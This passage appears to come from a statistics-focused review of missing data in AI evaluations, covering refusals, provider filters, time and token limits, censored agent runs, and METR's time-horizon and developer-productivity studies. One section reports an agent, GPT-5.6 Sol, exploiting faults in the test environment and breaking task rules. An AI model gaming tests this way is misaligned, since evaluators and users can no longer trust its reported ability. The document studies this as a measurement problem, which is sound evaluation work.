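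Refusals cluster by provider too, as *RefusalBench* showed, and how well AI models choose what to refuse seems to depend on their family. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, tested 16 AI models and measured the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. Model family predicted this correlation better than size or accuracy. The Claude models and most of the Qwen models had higher correlations than their accuracy would suggest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models had lower ones. A correction that assumes every AI model is equally good at refusing the questions it would get wrong could therefore favour some families over others.

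### When ρ measures provider policy

In the PISA data, ρ was usually positive, so students who left more items unanswered tended to be weaker. Among AI models, ρ can be negative if the strongest ones have the strictest filters.

Okonkwo and colleagues' results show how this can happen. On MedXpertQA Text, Claude Fable 5 had the highest conditional accuracy of the four AI models, at 66.1%, and refused 12.4% of items, while the others refused at most 0.3%. The correlation between conditional accuracy and the share of items answered is −0.97. Fisher's formula gives an interval from about −1.00 to −0.13, which appears to rule out zero even with only four AI models. But the negative estimate comes from one company's decision to put a filter on Fable 5. Among the other three AI models, the correlation is weakly positive.

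A joint model fitted to such data would treat refusals as a sign of ability. Suppose ρ = −0.5 and a provider puts the same strict filter on a small, weak AI model, which lowers its ξ to −2. From that ξ, the joint model would predict an ability of +1, well above average. If the AI model answered ten items and its marks alone gave an ability of 0.5, the filter would raise its estimate to 0.67, compared with 0.36 for an analysis that ignores the gaps.

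*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in several languages, warns against reading differences in refusal rates solely as differences in capability, because they may reflect provider policy. One remedy is to include the provider in the equation for R, so that ρ describes differences between AI models from the same provider. This can completely change the result:

| Provider | Abilities of its three AI models | Share of items answered |
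|---|---|---|
| A, with a strict filter | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 70%, 75%, 80% |
| B, with a lenient filter | −1.0, −0.5, 0.0 | 90%, 95%, 100% |

The correlation between a model's ability and the number of items it answers is +1 within each provider but −0.71 across all six models. Only the within-provider correlation shows whether a provider's weaker models tend to leave more items unanswered. Calculating it requires several models per provider with different refusal rates, which many leaderboards don't have.

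### Signs that the data are not enough

An evaluator can often see from the fitted model that the data contain too little information:

- Separation occurs when some group of items or AI models has only gaps or no gaps at all. The best-fitting effect of that group on R is then infinite, and the software reports a huge value with a huge standard error. Most task families in *DISCERN* are like this for Fable 5.
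- An AI model with almost no gaps has a similar problem, because its ξ is hardly measurable. In *HealMed*, GPT-5.4 refused about two of 3,600 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.
- The fitting procedure may fail to converge, or give different answers from different starting values. *How much can we learn about missing data?* reports that an unrestricted model of a psychiatric trial could not be fitted, because many combinations of parameter values explained the data about equally well.
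- In a Bayesian analysis, the final distribution for ρ may look much like the one the analyst assumed at the start, which means the data added little.
- Leaving out one provider may greatly change ρ or reverse its sign, as leaving out Fable 5 does above. The evaluator should repeat the fit without each provider in turn.

Adding a penalty or a stronger prior usually makes the software converge, but the prior then supplies information that the data lack. The evaluator should therefore try several priors and report how much the corrected score changes.

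A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong about the missing answers, because its missing-at-random counterpart would pass them too. Choosing between the two requires a different kind of data.

### Variables that add information

One useful kind of variable affects whether an answer is missing but not what the answer would be. Economists call this an instrument, and the assumption that it has no effect on the answer an exclusion restriction. A provider's filter setting could qualify if the same AI model runs behind both a strict and a lenient filter. An evaluator can also create an instrument by randomising a limit. Suppose half the items, chosen at random, get a short token limit and the rest a long one:

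| Token limit | Right | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| Long | 66% | 29% | 5% |

If the AI model finishes every item under the long limit that it would finish under the short one, the long limit recovers an extra 25% of items. The model answers 40% of these correctly (10% of all items), half its 80% accuracy on items finished under the short limit. The worst-case bounds on overall accuracy are 56% and 86% under the short limit, and 66% and 71% under the long limit, which still leaves 5% of items unknown. The exclusion restriction fails if the AI model knows its limit and reasons less carefully when the limit is short, because the limit then affects its answers as well as whether it finishes.

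A shadow variable works the other way round. It is related to the answer but, once we know whether the answer would be right, tells us nothing more about whether it is missing. The second AI model's marks played this part in the earlier calculation of the tested model's accuracy on the refused items:

q = (0.7 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.6

The denominator is the difference between the second model's success rate on items the tested model got right (0.9) and its rate on items the tested model got wrong (0.4). The calculation works only if these two rates differ, which is a simple case of what statisticians call completeness. If they are close, a small error in the second model's success rate on the refused items becomes a large error in q. With 100 refused items, that success rate of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points. Dividing by 0.5 gives q a standard error of about 9 points. If the two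 rates had been 0.75 and 0.65, the standard error of q would be 46 points, and the estimate would be useless.

Chen and colleagues therefore developed a method for "weak" shadow variables, which need not satisfy completeness and give bounds instead of a single estimate. In their tests on customer ratings, the midpoints of these bounds had about 41% less error than standard methods for data missing not at random. They also found that their AI-generated measurements added little or nothing to predictions of who left a rating, once the true rating was known. They could check this because the ratings in their tests were known, but an evaluator can't check it for real refusals, because the refused answers are unknown.

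### Re-running a random sample of the missing items

The most direct solution is to rerun a random sample of the missing items with access approved by the developer, for example to the same version of the AI model without its filter. Disguising prompts to get past the filter is a poor substitute because it may change both which items get through and how well the model answers them.

Suppose an AI model answers 800 of 1,000 items and gets 80% of them, or 640, right. The evaluator re-runs 50 of the 200 missing items, and the AI model gets 30 right, or 60%. The estimated accuracy on all items is

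(640 + 0.6 × 200) / 1,000 = 76%

The 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 points. Since it applies to only a fifth of the benchmark, it adds just 1.4 points to the standard error of the total. The 95% interval from the follow-up is therefore about 73% to 79%, whereas the worst-case bounds were 64% and 84%. This requires no assumption about ability, normality or the reason for the gaps. (The interval is slightly too wide, because the sample includes a quarter of all the missing items.)

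The sample also tests the joint model. If the model had predicted 75% accuracy on those 50 items, the observed 60% would be more than two standard errors below the prediction, which would suggest that the corrected score is too high.

The method depends on getting an answer to nearly every sampled item, because each one that stays unanswered widens the bounds by 0.4 points.

Pan and colleagues do a complete follow-up of this kind for refusals that the AI model itself writes. After a normal run, they ask every refused question again with instructions that don't allow the model to decline. This shows how often each model would have answered those questions correctly, as long as forcing an answer doesn't change its accuracy. The method doesn't help with questions that an external filter blocks both times.

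Okonkwo and colleagues' re-run of the rare-disease cases shows what happens when the answered items are not a random sample. With the reworded prompt, Fable 5 answered only 104 of the 1,115 cases it had refused. Okonkwo and colleagues describe the answered cases as self-selected, and the refusal rates they give for four groups of cases show how strongly:

| Source of cases | Originally refused | Answered in the re-run |
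|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 2 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 54 |
| HMS | 82 | 42 |
| MME | 40 | 6 |

RAMEDIS, which is largely inherited metabolic disorders, makes up 56% of the refused cases but only 2% of the new answers. HMS makes up 7% of the refused cases and 40% of the answers. Weighting the groups by size would not fix this mismatch, because two answers are too few to represent the 624 RAMEDIS cases.

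If the 104 cases had been a random sample, Fable 5's 39.4% accuracy on them would be an estimate of its accuracy on all the refused cases, with a standard error of about 5 points. Because they were not, the new answers only slightly narrow the worst-case bounds. A fair comparison with the other AI models would use their results on the same 104 cases.

### Varying what the data cannot fix

When no follow-up is possible, the evaluator can vary the part of the joint model that the data can't identify. *Analysis of Missingness Scenarios for Observational Health Data* recommends this when a value affects its own chance of being missing, because the average then can't be identified without further assumptions.

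Su and colleagues show how to do it without disturbing the fit. They studied women with HIV, more than half of whom left before the end of a study with 12 planned visits. They fitted a shared-parameter model to counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and then let each woman's trend change after she left:

change in slope = a × (12 − last visit) / 11 × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the woman's slope, given her observed data. Setting a = 0 gives the joint model's prediction. A woman who left after the first visit gets the full change, and one who missed only the last visit gets an eleventh of it. Su and colleagues expected counts to fall faster after dropout, so they allowed values of a from −2 to 0, with −1 the most likely. The observed data have the same likelihood for every value of a, because a affects only the predictions for missing visits.

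For a benchmark, the evaluator can fit the joint model once and then add the sensitivity parameter δ to the predicted log-odds of each missing answer. In the ten-item example, θ was about 0.12 and the missing items had difficulties of 0, 1 and 2:

| δ | Expected right answers among the three missing | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.21 | 52.1% |
| −1 | 0.48 | 54.8% |
| 0 | 0.95 | 59.5% |
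| +1 | 1.58 | 65.8% |

The missing-at-random counterpart's score of 61.8% corresponds to a δ of about 0.4. All the information the joint model took from the gaps therefore has the same effect on this score as a change of about 0.4 in δ, which the data can't estimate.

Even a small follow-up sample gives a better range for δ than guesswork. In the 1,000-item example, accuracy was 80% on answered items and 60% on re-run items. If the two sets of items are equally hard, δ is about −1.0 (95% interval −1.5 to −0.4). An evaluator could use that range for other runs of the same AI model, provided the filter and the kinds of item are similar.

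## Handling time limits, abandoned tasks and voided runs

Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. A single attempt, called a run, can take hours and millions of tokens, so evaluators set limits. A run can end without a usable result because it reached a limit, because the agent gave up early, or because the evaluator voided it. How to score it depends on the cause and on the target quantity:

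| What ended the run | Evidence in the log | If the score measures the product | If the score measures ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's limit | Timeout, or a stop reason for length | Failure, if users face the same limit | Censored observation |
| The agent gave up | Normal ending with budget left | Failure | Usually a failure |
| The evaluator voided it for a technical fault | Crash report or restart | Missing value, if users would not meet the fault | Missing value |
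| The evaluator voided it for rule-breaking | Reviewer's flag | Failure | Failure or missing value |

An observation is censored when we know only that something had not happened by a certain time. For example, if a limit stops a run after an hour, the agent either needs more than an hour for the task or can't do it at all.

In a hypothetical example of 100 runs with a two-hour limit, 40 succeed in the first hour. A server fault then stops 20 of the 60 unfinished runs, and 10 of the remaining 40 succeed in the second hour.

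| Treatment of the 20 stopped runs | Estimated success within two hours |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 50/100 = 50% |
| Dropped | 50/80 = 62.5% |
| Censored after one hour | 40% + 60% × 10/40 = 55% |

Dropping the stopped runs makes the figure too high, because the fault could only stop runs that had not yet succeeded. The last row is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard method for censored times. It assumes that the stopped runs would have done as well as the 40 that continued, which is reasonable for a random fault.

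If the agent had instead given up on those 20 runs, they would probably have been the ones going badly, so 55% would be too high. If it had kept going, its success rate could have been anywhere from 50% to 70%. *A Characterization of Missingness at Random* (Njagi, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1975 result by Tsiatis that explains why more data would not help. Each run shows when the agent succeeded or when it quit, never both, so the data can't show how the two times are related.

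Evaluators can prevent agents from abandoning tasks. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), each agent has a budget of 100 million tokens per task, and if it exits early, the evaluators resume the session from where it stopped. This measures what the agent can do when made to continue, which may be more than a user would get from it.

### How much limits change scores

Raising a time limit is the best way to find out whether it hides ability. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the limits for Terminal-Bench 2.1. At the standard limits, more than half of all failed runs ended in a timeout. The share varied by harness (the software that connects an AI model to its tools), from 18% with Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code, although the models tested with each harness also differed.

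Some agents were then given up to 32 times the standard time. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher with the Codex harness than with one called Terminus-2, and the extra time closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 was slower, and had scored lower mostly because it ran out of time. Few timeouts remained at the largest limit, except among small Qwen models, so most tasks still unsolved were real failures for the setups tested.

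Memory and disk limits can have the same effect but are harder to spot, because a program that runs out of memory may look like the agent's mistake. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 tasks and found that about 29% of them had environment problems, such as resource limits that were too tight. If even a known correct solution can't run within the limits, a failed run is not evidence about the agent's ability, and the evaluator should treat it as missing. Their rule is to allow at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and its tests need. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a difference of 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest resources.

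Token limits matter much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six AI models with budgets well above the usual ones:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
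| Terminal-Bench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Part of these gains comes from extra attempts, because models could submit repeatedly and McFadyen and colleagues counted their best answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they were not. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed small budget can understate progress between generations.

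An evaluator can use one set of long runs to estimate scores at many smaller token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues score each run as zero before the token where it first reached its final score, and give it that score from then on. They then average over runs at each budget. *OfficeTown* (2026) does something similar with turns, the steps in an agent's run. The method assumes that an agent would work the same way under a tighter limit, which may be false if it knows the limit and hurries.

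The end of the curve shows whether the largest budget was enough. McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope there as

g = [score at the limit − score at half the limit] / log₁₀ 2

The quantity g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. If doubling the budget raises a score from 60% to 61.5%, g is 1.5/log₁₀(2), or about 5. A value below 1 counts as a plateau. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, while all six had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget. An unfinished HealthBench run is therefore much more likely to be a failure than an unfinished Terminal-Bench run.

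Time limits can also change the order of a model's scores across areas. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write new benchmark tasks of a suitable difficulty. With 45 minutes per task, the model Kimi K3 scored 0.31 on tasks based on AutomationBench, 0.18 on those based on Terminal-Bench-Science and 0.06 on those based on Terminal-Bench. With 180 minutes, its score rose most on the Terminal-Bench tasks and was highest on the Terminal-Bench-Science tasks. The comparison covers one model and 24 original tasks, but it shows that an apparent weakness in one area may reflect a need for more time.

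Evaluators also disagree about how to treat partial work. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data science benchmark, marks a run as a timeout if it exceeds its time budget, even if the agent has already written a submission file. In *OfficeTown*'s tests on JobBench, a run that reaches the token limit keeps its partial grade. The first rule suits tasks with a strict deadline, while the second suits cases where a user could still use unfinished work.

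Terminal-Bench 4.0 now allows eight hours for every task, so frontier models rarely or never time out. Most remaining errors are refusals and exhausted output-token limits. The maintainers also removed two tasks because models refused them, which leaves fewer missing results but changes what the score covers.

### Omitted and not-reached items

Psychometricians make a similar distinction between omitted and not-reached items. A student omits an item by skipping it and answering a later one. Not-reached items are those left unanswered at the end of the test, usually because time ran out. An omission may reflect a lack of knowledge or confidence, while a not-reached item mainly reflects how fast the student worked.

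Guo and Xu cover both kinds in one equation. With Φ for the cumulative normal curve, which converts any number into a probability, it is

P(item j is missing) = Φ(γ₀ − ξ_i + ζ_j + γ₁ × earlier gaps + γ₂Y_ij)

Here ξ is the student's response propensity and ζ is the item's tendency to go unanswered. The γ₁ term makes a gap more likely after earlier gaps, which represents students running out of time. In one of their simulations, γ₀ is −1.1 and γ₁ is 0.04. If an average student would get an average item wrong, the chance of a gap is then 14% with no earlier gaps and 24% after ten. A strict time limit is more abrupt, since every item after it is missing.

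Response times describe the process more directly. In a model that Wim van der Linden published in 2007, each student has an ability θ and a speed τ (tau), and the two may be correlated. Ability determines the chance of a right answer, while speed determines how long an answer takes:

log time = item's time demand − τ + random variation

Suppose a student spends the full hour of a 20-item test on the first 15 items. The last five are missing because of the time spent on the others, which the computer has recorded. If the analyst includes the times in the model, the not-reached items are missing at random. Without the times, the missingness is informative whenever speed and ability are related.

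In 2019, Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier proposed using this model for items that students don't reach because of time limits, and describing each student by both ability and speed. Adding the joint model's equation for R can account for omissions as well, giving each student three correlated traits: ability, speed and response propensity. The researchers' later PISA study, described earlier, reported these components separately.

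This solution applies directly to an agent that works through a list of tasks with one shared time budget. Most agent benchmarks instead give each task its own limit. That limit removes the tasks that take the agent unusually long, and the agent's times on other tasks only partly explain why these are missing. The statistical model has to include the time spent on each unfinished task as a censored observation.

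### Latency-Response Theory

The Latency-Response Theory of Xu and colleagues, introduced earlier, applies the same idea to AI, with the length of a model's reasoning in place of time. For AI model i's mark Y and reasoning length T on item j, in tokens, its equations are:

P(Y_ij = 1) = Φ(a_jθ_i + b_j)

log T_ij = ω_j − φ_jτ_i + random variation with variance λ_j

correlation of θ_i and τ_i = ρ

In the first equation, b is the item's easiness. In the second, ω is the typical log length of reasoning on the item, and φ is how strongly length depends on the AI model's speed. A higher speed means shorter reasoning. Both traits have a variance of 1.

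The four mathematics benchmarks were MATH500 (500 questions), AMC23 (40), AIME24 (30) and AIME25 (30). Xu and colleagues ran their open models, of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with two prompts, one of which included a worked example. They counted each combination of model and prompt as a separate respondent and removed those with no right answers, which left 138.

More able models wrote longer reasoning, so the estimated ρ was strongly negative on all four benchmarks, and more negative on the harder ones. A token limit would therefore tend to stop stronger models more often. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, timeouts were the main cause of failure for the weakest agents. Evaluators should therefore check on each benchmark whether limits stop stronger or weaker models more often.

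To test predictions, Xu and colleagues pooled the three smaller benchmarks and estimated the item parameters from 100 respondents. For the other respondents, they estimated ability from four-fifths of the questions and predicted the marks on the rest. The joint model's average absolute error was 0.183, compared with 0.269 for an item response model without lengths, and it did better in all five splits of the questions. However, the same AI model could appear in both groups with different prompts, which probably made prediction easier for both methods.

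Lengths help because they say something about ability before the marks do. The statistical precision of an ability estimate is

1/(1 − ρ²) + information from the marks

The first term is 1 when ρ = 0 and 2.8 when ρ = −0.8. The extra 1.8 adds about as much information as three items with a discrimination of 1 and a 50% chance of success. This gain doesn't grow with the number of items, so, like the information from gaps in the earlier joint model, it matters most on short benchmarks.

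Under the joint model, reasoning length can also affect rank. On AIME25, one version of Qwen3-30B got 15 questions right with an average of 5,168 tokens, and another got 14 right with 5,922, but the joint model ranked the second one higher. Using length as evidence may be sensible when both scores are uncertain, but on a competitive leaderboard a developer might gain by training a model to write more.

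### Adapting the model to runs that a limit cuts off

Xu and colleagues capped output at 10,240 tokens, but their likelihood treats every recorded length as that of a finished response. Qwen3-32B averaged 8,333 tokens on AIME25, so it probably hit the cap on many of the questions, although they call the cap generous because human solutions to similar problems rarely exceed 1,000 tokens.

The first change is to the length equation. When a limit of C tokens stops a run, the evaluator knows only that the full length would have been greater than C. The likelihood for that run should use the probability

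P(T_ij > C) = Φ((ω_j − φ_jτ_i − log C) / √λ_j)

For example, suppose an item has a typical length of 8,000 tokens, φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25. A slow model with τ = −1 has a typical length of about 13,200 tokens and a 69% chance of exceeding the cap. A fast model with τ = 1 has a typical length of about 4,900 tokens and a 7% chance of exceeding it. If the evaluator had many such items and recorded every capped run as exactly 10,240 tokens, the slow model's estimated speed would be about −0.3 instead of −1. If ρ is negative, that error would also lower the model's estimated ability.

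The second change is to the marks, since a capped run without a final answer would normally count as wrong. That is correct if the target is success within 10,240 tokens. If the target is success with enough tokens to finish, the likelihood should omit the mark but keep the information that the run was long.

The third change is the hardest. The statistical model assumes that, given θ and τ, the length of the reasoning on an item is unrelated to whether the answer is right. But a model that takes unusually long on one item is often struggling with it. If so, the capped answers would have been worse than the statistical model predicts, which is the within-model bias described earlier. Xu and colleagues recognise that some models write long but wrong reasoning on hard items, and suggest letting the distribution of lengths depend on whether the answer is right. For capped runs, we can't check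 that dependence without answers from beyond the cap. An evaluator could get some of these answers by re-running a random sample of the capped runs with a larger limit.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the runs that broke the rules

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" instead of a percentage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. (The human times are uncertain too: in a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%.)

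METR launches six runs on each of more than 100 software tasks, with limits on time and tokens. If the equipment breaks, it restarts the affected runs. Afterwards it checks whether the agent had enough tokens and uses AI models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for runs that broke the rules. Finally, it fits a logistic curve for the probability of success against task length and finds the length at which that probability is 50%.

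Restarting a run is a good way to replace a missing value if the fault was random. But if long runs crash more often and the evaluator keeps restarting until one finishes, the finished runs will include too many short ones.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more rule-breaking than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. The agent had exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

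| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It also considers results above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, because too few of the tasks are that long. It based its overall judgement that the model was not far beyond the state of the art on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

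If the goal is to measure how often the agent completes a task within the rules, it is right to count runs that broke them as failures, since a user who asks for a working program gets no benefit from a manipulated test. If the goal is to estimate what the agent could have done had it followed the rules, those runs are missing values, but discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

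An invented example shows why this is so damaging. An agent makes six runs on each of four tasks:

| Human time for the task | Honest successes | Honest failures | Rule-breaking runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 64 hours | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If the rule-breaking runs count as failures, a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length crosses 50% at 8 hours. If they count as successes, the curve is flat at 92% and never crosses 50%. If the evaluator discards them, the 64-hour task drops out of the data and the curve crosses at about 14 hours. That estimate depends largely on the two 16-hour runs that followed the rules. It would have been about 4 hours if both had failed and over 1,000 hours if both had succeeded. METR's interval of 13 to 11,400 hours shows similar instability.

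A joint model could not have restored the lost results. It would estimate the agent's ability from the shorter tasks and extend the curve to the longer ones, as the fit to the remaining runs already does. Adding other AI models could show whether those that break the rules more often tend to be stronger or weaker, which would slightly adjust the estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. But adding them would not show whether this agent could honestly have finished the tasks on which it broke the rules.

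Latent ignorability is also implausible here. An agent may be more likely to break the rules when the honest approach is failing, so whether a result is missing would depend on what that result would have been. The agent could also take a shortcut on a task it could have done properly, and the remaining data are consistent with both explanations.

The figures of 11.3 and 270 hours are therefore best read as a range for what the agent would have achieved within the rules, ignoring sampling error and assuming METR caught all the rule-breaking. Narrowing that range would require rerunning the same long tasks with the faults repaired and the rules made clearer. METR believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often agents break the rules, so a fair comparison would require running other AI models on the same revised tasks.

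Longer tasks would help with the 16-hour ceiling, but they give information about ability only if the agent makes some honest attempts at them.

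## Handling human participants and judges who drop out

AI evaluations can also lose data when human participants or AI judges drop out. A developer may leave an experiment, or a contractor may give up on a task before the evaluator can measure how long it takes. AI judges sometimes decline to grade other models' answers. The human cases closely resemble the medical studies for which statisticians developed the joint model, because each person is measured several times and may stop for reasons related to what the next measurement would have shown.

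### Developers who did not want to work without AI

METR's first productivity study, run in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) describes a second study, which began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task before starting it, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on it.

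| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new estimates unreliable because data were missing in three ways:

- Some developers would not join, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more of them.
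- Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.
- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI on it. One finished none of these tasks.

All three probably hide the largest time savings, so METR thinks the true savings are likely to be larger than its estimates.

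Withheld and unfinished tasks cause different errors. Developers withhold a task before METR assigns it to a condition, so the two conditions still have comparable tasks. The estimate is right for submitted tasks but probably too low for the developers' work as a whole. Unfinished tasks are missing mainly from the no-AI condition, which biases the comparison between conditions.

Suppose each condition has 50 routine tasks and 50 tasks that suit AI. The routine tasks take two hours with or without AI, while the others take eight hours without it and four with it. The geometric mean, which averages times by their ratios, is 4 hours without AI and 2.8 hours with it, a saving of 29%. If developers abandon half the eight-hour tasks, the mean without AI falls to 3.2 hours and the apparent saving falls to 11%.

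Forecasts can help here because developers estimated, before each assignment, how long the task would take with and without AI. In the example, comparing only tasks with the same forecast gives savings of 0% and 50%, and the geometric mean of the two time ratios again gives a saving of 29%. This works because the unfinished tasks are missing at random given the forecast. But if developers abandon tasks that turn out to be harder than they forecast, the remaining no-AI times are still too short.

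### A joint model of time saved and tasks finished

TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found an overall saving of 6%. TFD also fitted a model with a random AI effect for each developer. The average saving in that model was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%.

This is half of a joint model. The other half would be an equation for whether the developer finishes the task:

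log T_ik = α_i + λ log F_ik + b_i A_ik + random variation

log-odds of R_ik = 1: γ₀ + γ₁A_ik + γ₂(1 − A_ik)b_i

T is the time developer i takes on task k, and F is the developer's forecast of that time without AI. A is 1 if the developer may use AI and 0 if not, and R is 1 if the developer finishes the task. The random effect α is the developer's usual pace, and b is the effect of AI on that developer's log time. AI saves no time if b = 0 and halves the time if b = −0.69.

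Both equations contain b, so unfinished tasks can change the estimate of a developer's time saving. If γ₂ is positive, the developers whom AI helps most are the least likely to finish tasks without it. With γ₀ = 3 and γ₂ = 4, a developer who saves no time with AI finishes 95% of no-AI tasks, and one whose task time AI halves finishes 56%. Suppose these two kinds of developer are equally common, and one developer leaves two of five no-AI tasks unfinished. The probability that AI halves this developer's task time is then about 95%, before we look at any task times.

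Such evidence is useful because the study has only about 14 tasks per developer, or seven in each condition. If log times vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% interval for a developer who truly saves 25% runs from 68% less time to 73% more. However, estimating γ₂ requires developers who finished some tasks in both conditions and left others unfinished, and there may be too few of these among the 57.

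The equation for R should include how much time developers expect AI to save, because they use that forecast to decide whether to finish a task. Otherwise, the model could overestimate how much AI helps when developers simply dislike working without it. METR warns that developers' reports of large savings can be quite unreliable. TFD found a saving of 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest, so forecasts carry some information about real savings, but apparently not much.

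### People and tasks with no record

A withheld task has no forecast, no assigned condition and no R. Since METR doesn't know how many such tasks there were, it can't even calculate worst-case bounds. The same is true of developers who never joined. A joint model fitted to the 57 participants would describe developers like them, and extending it to those who didn't join would depend entirely on the assumed distribution of b.

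TFD tries a rough scenario in which half the tasks and half the developers are missing. It assumes that the missing developers save as much as the developer AI helped most in the sample, and that the missing tasks have larger savings than the observed ones. These assumptions raise the overall saving to about 20%. They deliberately lean towards a large saving, and TFD says that the calculation can't truly correct for selection.

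Even this scenario may be too cautious, because the missing tasks could be more extreme than any in the data. If 10% of a developer's tasks would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, and AI saved 6% of the time on the rest, the overall time saving would be 25%.

The first study may have had similar gaps. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant agrees with METR that selection effects also affected that study. The change from +19% to −18% may therefore partly reflect differences in which developers and tasks each study included. METR has first-study results for the developers who did not return, so it could at least check whether AI had helped them more than it helped the developers who returned.

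METR is considering several new designs. It could give developers a fixed set of tasks, so that nobody could withhold one. Every unfinished task would then have a record that a joint model could use, but developers would no longer choose their own tasks. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. It expects that developers would then withhold fewer tasks but be even more selective about joining. Shorter experiments with higher pay might reduce all three kinds of gap.

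### Human times from successful attempts only

METR's time horizons depend on how long people take to do each task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They paid skilled contractors to attempt the tasks and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. On their main set of longer tasks, 286 of about 460 attempts succeeded. For 21 of 169 tasks, they had no usable human time and relied on researchers' estimates.

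Kwa and colleagues left out failed human attempts partly because many had causes that would not affect an AI model, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of relevant expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a more profitable task. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the longest ones, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded.

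We can estimate how large this error might be. In a 2026 sensitivity note, METR models individual log times as varying around a task's true length with a standard deviation of 0.78. Suppose everyone would finish eventually, but all stop after eight hours, the most that METR paid for:

| True length | Finish within 8 hours | Length estimated from successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Over 99% | 1.0 hours |
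| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

An AI model that succeeds on half of the eight-hour tasks would then get a time horizon of 4.3 hours. The error grows with task length, so progress would look slower than it is as AI models reach longer tasks.

One remedy is to treat a failed attempt as censored, like an agent's run that reaches a time limit. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, agrees that this would increase the estimated task lengths. But contractors who quit because the work was going badly, like agents that give up, would probably have needed longer than the correction assumes. The analyst can reasonably exclude contractors who lacked the expertise, because the target is the time an expert needs. METR would therefore need a recorded reason for each failure, just as an evaluator does for each missing AI answer.

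A joint model could also give each contractor a speed that affects both the time taken and the chance of finishing. It would need several attempts by each contractor, on tasks that others also attempted. Contractors' speed matters because the better contractors may have taken on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter. ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis raised time horizons by counting failed attempts, could not test for this without more data from METR. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, but ErnestScribbler says this untested bias could change it.

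Another proposal is to count every human failure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the task length up to which an AI model is more reliable than the human contractors. On this measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But counting every failure treats contractors who gave up for a better-paid task as unable to do the work. Kwa and colleagues consider the contractors' own time horizon, about 1.5 hours by METR's usual method, artificially low for the same reason.

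Task lengths can also err in the opposite direction. On a handful of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so METR says its task lengths probably overestimate the time a professional would need in a familiar job. Including failed attempts would not correct this, because it depends on whose time the measure should describe.

### What METR's sensitivity note tests

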